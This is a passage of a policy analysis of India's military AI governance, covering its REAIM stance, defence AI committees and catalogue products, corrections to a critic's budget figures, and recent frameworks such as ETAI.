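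This does not solve her puzzle, because the REAIM texts are voluntary too. The more obvious difference is that India hosted the New Delhi summit and had a large say in its agenda and wording, while the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM. If that difference explains India's choices, its record on civilian AI is a poor guide to whether it will sign military texts written by others. But one pair of summits is weak evidence, and civilian AI raises fewer questions about secrecy and deterrence wherever the meeting is held.

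### The case for waiting

India's conduct amounts to a policy of "wait and watch", and recent events have made it easier to defend. The American process lost its sponsor within two years of its launch, and both leading AI powers have stopped backing REAIM. China endorsed the first REAIM text but neither of the next two. Meanwhile, the UN has begun its own discussions of military AI, which are open to every state and which India has supported. India has so far lost little by waiting, and it has avoided commitments that its rivals might not have kept.

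Waiting also has drawbacks. Mohan warned in her chapter that responsible innovation was becoming a condition, at least on paper, for taking part in global networks, and that India would have to decide which priorities it valued. That has not happened with the United States, because Washington has itself lost interest in such conditions. Her warning may still apply to European partners, most of which have signed the Pathways.

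A more practical drawback is that India misses out on shared experience. The American working groups dealt with assurance (how to test a system), accountability (who answers for it) and oversight (who supervises it). The Pathways encourage similar exchanges, along with joint exercises and help for developing countries. Armed forces that are new to AI have the most to learn from such cooperation. India can get some of this experience through bilateral partnerships, but it has less influence over the common practices that other militaries adopt.

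Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to take over REAIM, now that the United States and China are less engaged, and to use it for practical cooperation. They do not single out India, but their argument is the best reason for India to reconsider its refusal. India could now be among the largest military powers in the group, whereas in 2023 it would have been one more signatory of a text that the great powers had already endorsed. It could ask for changes in return for joining, for example on human rights law. The present members might refuse, since many of them regard that law as binding in wartime.

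The next opportunity is the fourth summit, which Kenya announced in June 2026 and plans to host in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Manoj Harjani, who wrote the RSIS commentary, suggests working groups on specific issues, a permanent platform for companies and wider regional consultations. He thinks the summit should not aim mainly at another outcome document. This approach might suit India better, because its officials could join the technical work without the government having to endorse a text.

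## India's defence AI programme and Mohan's criticism of it

In her 2024 chapter, Mohan describes a programme with many committees, laboratories and products, but no published plan connecting them and hardly any way to tell which products work. Her criticism is still fairly sound, although she gets the budget wrong and the government has since filled some of the gaps.

### Who runs the programme

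The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), India's state military research body, has had a centre for AI and robotics since 1986, but the present programme dates from 2018. That year the defence ministry appointed a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the holding company Tata Sons. The task force reported in June, and the following February the ministry's Department of Defence Production issued an order acting on its advice, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019).

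The order created a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency. The defence minister chairs the council, whose members include the three service chiefs and the head of the DRDO. It is to meet twice a year, set the general direction and review whether the forces use AI ethically and safely. The agency adopts technical standards, reviews project priorities and checks that projects are delivered on time and within budget. Its chairman is the Secretary for Defence Production, who also oversees the state-owned arms firms, so the same official is responsible for many of the projects and for checking them.

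Each state firm has an AI roadmap, but Mohan notes that the roadmaps are not public, which leaves outsiders with the government's own totals. ELE Times' *Task Force Implementation of AI* carries a March 2022 release in which the ministry counted 61 projects, 26 of them complete. On 1 August, in the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), the ministry counted 70, with 40 complete. It did not define "completed" in either release. The ministry held its first exhibition of military AI in July, which may have sped up the 14 additional completions in those four months.

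The ministry launched 75 products at the exhibition, but that number is a poor measure of military capability because many of the products have little to do with fighting. The catalogue (Department of Defence Production, 2023) includes an alarm that warns train drivers of elephants on the line, a traffic-light system, maintenance software for the Delhi Metro, and a personnel chatbot that cost a shipyard 1.5 million rupees (about $18,000).

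The ministry commissions projects from start-ups through the iDEX (Innovations for Defence Excellence) scheme. Mohan's examples are Skylark Labs, which developed AI systems for use on the ground and in the air, and Sagar Defence Engineering, which developed uncrewed boats. The army also has its own centre at its telecommunications college, the navy has one at INS Valsura, and the air force has a unit called UDAAN. According to Mohan, most of these centres teach people to use existing systems. UDAAN also writes software, including a program for planning air campaigns.

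### What the services have

The army's Silent Sentry is a 3D-printed robot that patrols along a rail fixed to a border fence. It has an ordinary wireless camera with a night range of 30 metres. When the software detects a person, it sounds an alarm and compares the face with a database. Mohan lists "3D-printed sentry systems" and "rail-mounted robots" as separate products, but both are this robot. Another army system, PRISM, analyses video from cameras along the borders with Pakistan and China and alerts soldiers to suspicious movement, so they don't have to watch the screens continuously.

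The navy has an Autonomous Fast Intercept Boat. An operator can steer it by remote control, give it a series of waypoints, or define a mission and leave the boat to navigate. It avoids other vessels by itself, even in heavy traffic. Its intended uses include patrolling, rescuing people and intercepting fast boats.

The state firm Bharat Electronics developed software for the air force that monitors groups of hostile aircraft and infers their intent. In 2022 the software was finished but, according to its catalogue entry, had not yet been installed in the air defence network.

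Mohan takes some of these descriptions on trust. She writes, for example, that a program called PRO-HM+ has been known to predict aircraft maintenance needs "with a high confidence level", a phrase taken from the catalogue's sales description. By her own account, hardly anyone in India evaluates such claims.

### The "lethal autonomous weapons" in the catalogue

Mohan also writes that the catalogue includes "a few types" of LAWS. The catalogue has a LAWS section, and Defence Minister Rajnath Singh's website lists LAWS among the categories on show in July 2022. But the section contains only two products, and neither is a weapon. One is a dispenser that automatically releases flares and chaff to protect an aircraft from incoming missiles, and learns from earlier flights. The other helps a vehicle tow an artillery gun round hairpin bends.

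Two army products elsewhere in the catalogue come closer. The army's swarm drones can search an area together, distinguish people from animals and equipment, and attack targets beyond the operator's sight. However, the software only suggests to the operator how to deal with a threat, so a human presumably decides. The Storm Drone finds its own way through buildings without GPS and can carry a lethal payload. The entry doesn't specify who chooses the target. If a soldier does, only the drone's navigation is autonomous.

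Mohan seems to have repeated the government's label without checking the products under it. The catalogue is not evidence that India had LAWS in 2022, but it doesn't rule them out either, since the ministry would be unlikely to publicise a secret weapon. The label is more embarrassing for the government, because its defence ministry has applied the term to a towing aid while India argues at the UN for a definition of LAWS so narrow that it would exclude most existing weapons.

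### Mohan's argument

Mohan argues that India's organisation of military AI falls short of its ambitions. India wants to be a power in the field, but when she wrote, it had published no military AI strategy, and its only national AI strategy dated from 2018. Outsiders had to work out what the armed forces expected from AI from press releases and ministers' speeches.

She argues that the programme also lacks a central decision-making body, so the ministry, 16 state firms, the DRDO and the three services all develop systems with little coordination. Low funding makes this worse because it gives talented engineers little reason to work on defence. Almost nobody monitors or evaluates the systems, so India cannot tell which efforts deserve more money.

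Mohan relied mainly on open sources, so she can show only that India had not published a strategy, and it may have had an unpublished one. Publication matters if Parliament and outside experts are to hold the military to account. An unpublished strategy would be enough for coordination if everyone in the programme followed it.

Mohan's point about a central body also needs qualifying, because she describes the Defence AI Council. But under the 2019 order the council gives "guidance", and a committee of very senior people that meets twice a year is unlikely to direct 70 projects. The catalogue partly supports her view. Bharat Electronics and a private company, Crimson Energy Experts, each developed software to spot ships behaving suspiciously, and the army had at least three systems for detecting intruders. Such duplication can be useful when nobody knows which design will work best, but only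 if someone compares the results.

Decentralisation may also have had benefits. Mohan finds that the navy and air force use AI more creatively than the army, and they developed those uses under the loose arrangement she criticises. A strong central body might have made all three services buy the same equipment, such as border cameras.

On recruitment, Mohan singles out the five young scientists' laboratories that the DRDO announced in 2020, where everyone, including the director, must be under 35. Her anonymous expert told her that these laboratories struggle to find good staff because private firms pay far more. This is plausible, and the age limit can't help, since it excludes most experienced researchers. The government would probably reply that more than 1,000 professionals had taken certified courses in AI and machine learning at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology by August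 2022. But such courses are more likely to produce competent users than people who can design new systems.

### The budget

Mohan calls the defence AI budget "a paltry sum". She writes that the ministry announced INR10bn a year for five years, and that this was less than 0.002 percent of the INR5.94tn defence budget for 2023–24. The correct share is about 0.17 percent. The chapter's figure seems to be the plain fraction, 0.0017, with a percent sign attached, which makes the share look about a hundred times too small.

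The INR10bn figure is also wrong. The March 2022 release that Mohan cites lists Rs 1,000 crore (INR10bn) among the task force's 2018 recommendations. The ministry ordered much less. In 2019 it allocated INR1bn a year for five years to the project agency and told each of the three services to set aside INR1bn a year from its own budget. The August 2022 release, which Mohan cites elsewhere in the chapter, also gives INR1bn.

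She compares the AI budget with the INR15bn that the government allocated in 2023 to promoting digital payments. The table uses the same comparison.

| Annual sum | Amount | Share of 2023–24 defence budget | Relative to digital payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's recommendation | INR10bn | 0.17% | 67% |
| Ministry's allocation to the agency | INR1bn | 0.017% | 7% |
| Agency and three services together | INR4bn | 0.067% | 27% |

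The corrections strengthen Mohan's point. INR10bn would have been two-thirds of the sum for digital payments, so it would not have looked paltry in comparison. The agency's actual allocation was one-fifteenth of the digital payments sum, and the services' share was not new money.

Mohan's figure for the DRDO's allocation also contains a slip. She gives it as INR23bn, or about $2.8bn, and as almost 4 percent of the defence budget, but the dollar amount and the percentage both imply about INR230bn. The error doesn't affect her argument that the DRDO has spent little of its money on AI and has little to show for it.

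A more serious weakness is that the earmarked sum covers only part of India's spending on military AI. The DRDO also pays for AI research from its general budget, state firms have their own development funds, and the forces acquire some AI in weapons they buy for other reasons. Total spending could be several times the earmark. Nobody outside the government can work out the total, which is a reason to publish the strategy Mohan asks for.

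There is little sign that the earmark has grown. In May 2026, CENJOWS (2026), a think tank for the armed forces, still put it at INR1bn a year. The five years in the original order had passed by then, so either the ministry has renewed the allocation at the same level or CENJOWS was repeating an old figure. If the ministry renewed it, inflation has made it worth less than in 2019.

### The "hydra" proposal

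Mohan mainly proposes extending her "hydra approach" to the armed forces. They would keep their own rules, standards and strategy under an updated national policy and one apex body. In her original article for the Observer Research Foundation, she also complained that nobody officially monitored India's sectoral policies. She wanted the government to review new AI technologies regularly and to work more closely with industry, universities and civil society.

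Mohan observes that civilian and military AI systems often cannot work together. A national apex body would probably help with this, since it could set common standards for data and testing. Most of the problems she describes are inside the defence ministry, however, and it is less clear what the body would do about those. She does not explain whether it could overrule the ministry, see classified test results or move money between projects. Without such powers it would resemble the Defence AI Council but be further removed from the work, and a ministry used to keeping its own secrets would resist a body that had them. A simpler first step might be to give the existing council a permanent staff and control of a budget.

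### What has changed since the chapter

The armed forces now have a common AI policy. Pubby (2026), in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, reported in March that the Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the three services, had drawn it up. The policy covers uses including drone swarms, cyber operations and battlefield prediction. CENJOWS also mentions an army AI roadmap for 2025 to 2027, and Ikigai Law's *Defence Dispatch* (2026) describes a broader plan, Defence Forces Vision 2047, for the services to fight more closely together. The common policy is an improvement on what Mohan found, but how far it meets her criticism depends on whether it is published, because a policy that only officials can read does nothing for accountability, though it may improve coordination.

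According to Pubby, the policy "formally embraces" LAWS while retaining "meaningful human oversight". These nearly contradict each other under India's own UN definition of LAWS, which excludes human-supervised weapons. The armed forces probably use "LAWS" more loosely, for weapons that do much of the work themselves under supervision.

Coordination between the defence and foreign ministries has also improved somewhat. In January 2025 they held a three-day seminar on military AI and LAWS at the think tank MP-IDSA, with the last day closed to outsiders, according to the programme in the institute's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025). India submitted its detailed working paper on LAWS four months later. One seminar is modest evidence, but it suggests that the two ministries were no longer waiting for each other to act.

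The Integrated Defence Staff has since taken on more of the central role that Mohan found missing. On 27 October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam announced a five-year agreement with it to develop AI for all three services, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). The work includes research, training and decision support, and Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) also lists knowledge management. The services will have access to the same underlying models, and IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) adds that each service can then use lessons from the others' projects.

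If the projects go ahead, they will address Mohan's complaint that India's AI systems don't work together. They could also ease the recruitment problem, since the forces can use a private company's engineers instead of competing to hire them. Shared models let the services learn from each other, but they also spread mistakes. Target acquisition is one of the focus areas, so a fault in how a model recognises vehicles could appear in the army, navy and air force at once. Testing therefore matters more than it did when each service bought its own software.

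India now has criteria for such testing. In October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff, Anil Chauhan, and the head of the DRDO launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. The government portal IndiaAI reports that Chauhan considered it urgent because recent wars had shown how much AI was changing combat. The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It also includes detailed criteria and guidelines to help developers meet them, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). Gowri (2025), writing for the air power think tank CAPSS, notes that the principles are specific to defence, unlike NITI Aayog's earlier ones for civilian AI. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of Parliament, presented the framework on India's behalf to the UN First Committee in October 2026, according to IANS's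 *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

ETAI is the most direct response yet to Mohan's criticism, but the government still has to apply it. Its effect will depend largely on who evaluates the systems and whether those that fail can still enter service. If the DRDO judges its own products and keeps the results secret, India will have better internal testing but not the independent oversight that Mohan wants.

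Confidence in the programme has grown faster than the public evidence for it. The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that India is no longer a laggard in military AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal of the Integrated Defence Staff went further and said India was able to lead the world in using AI responsibly in conflict, according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. Earlier that month, India had declined to join the REAIM declaration on the same subject.

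The best-known claim of success in combat shows why evaluation matters. Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation reports that Dinesh Singh Rana, the head of India's nuclear command, said the army had used AI prediction tools against Chinese troops who tried to overwhelm Indian positions near Tawang in December 2022. Observers had previously assumed that the United States had warned India in advance, and both accounts could be true. But even if the software did predict the attack, one success is weak evidence without a count of its false alarms, because a program that predicts attacks often enough will eventually be right by chance.
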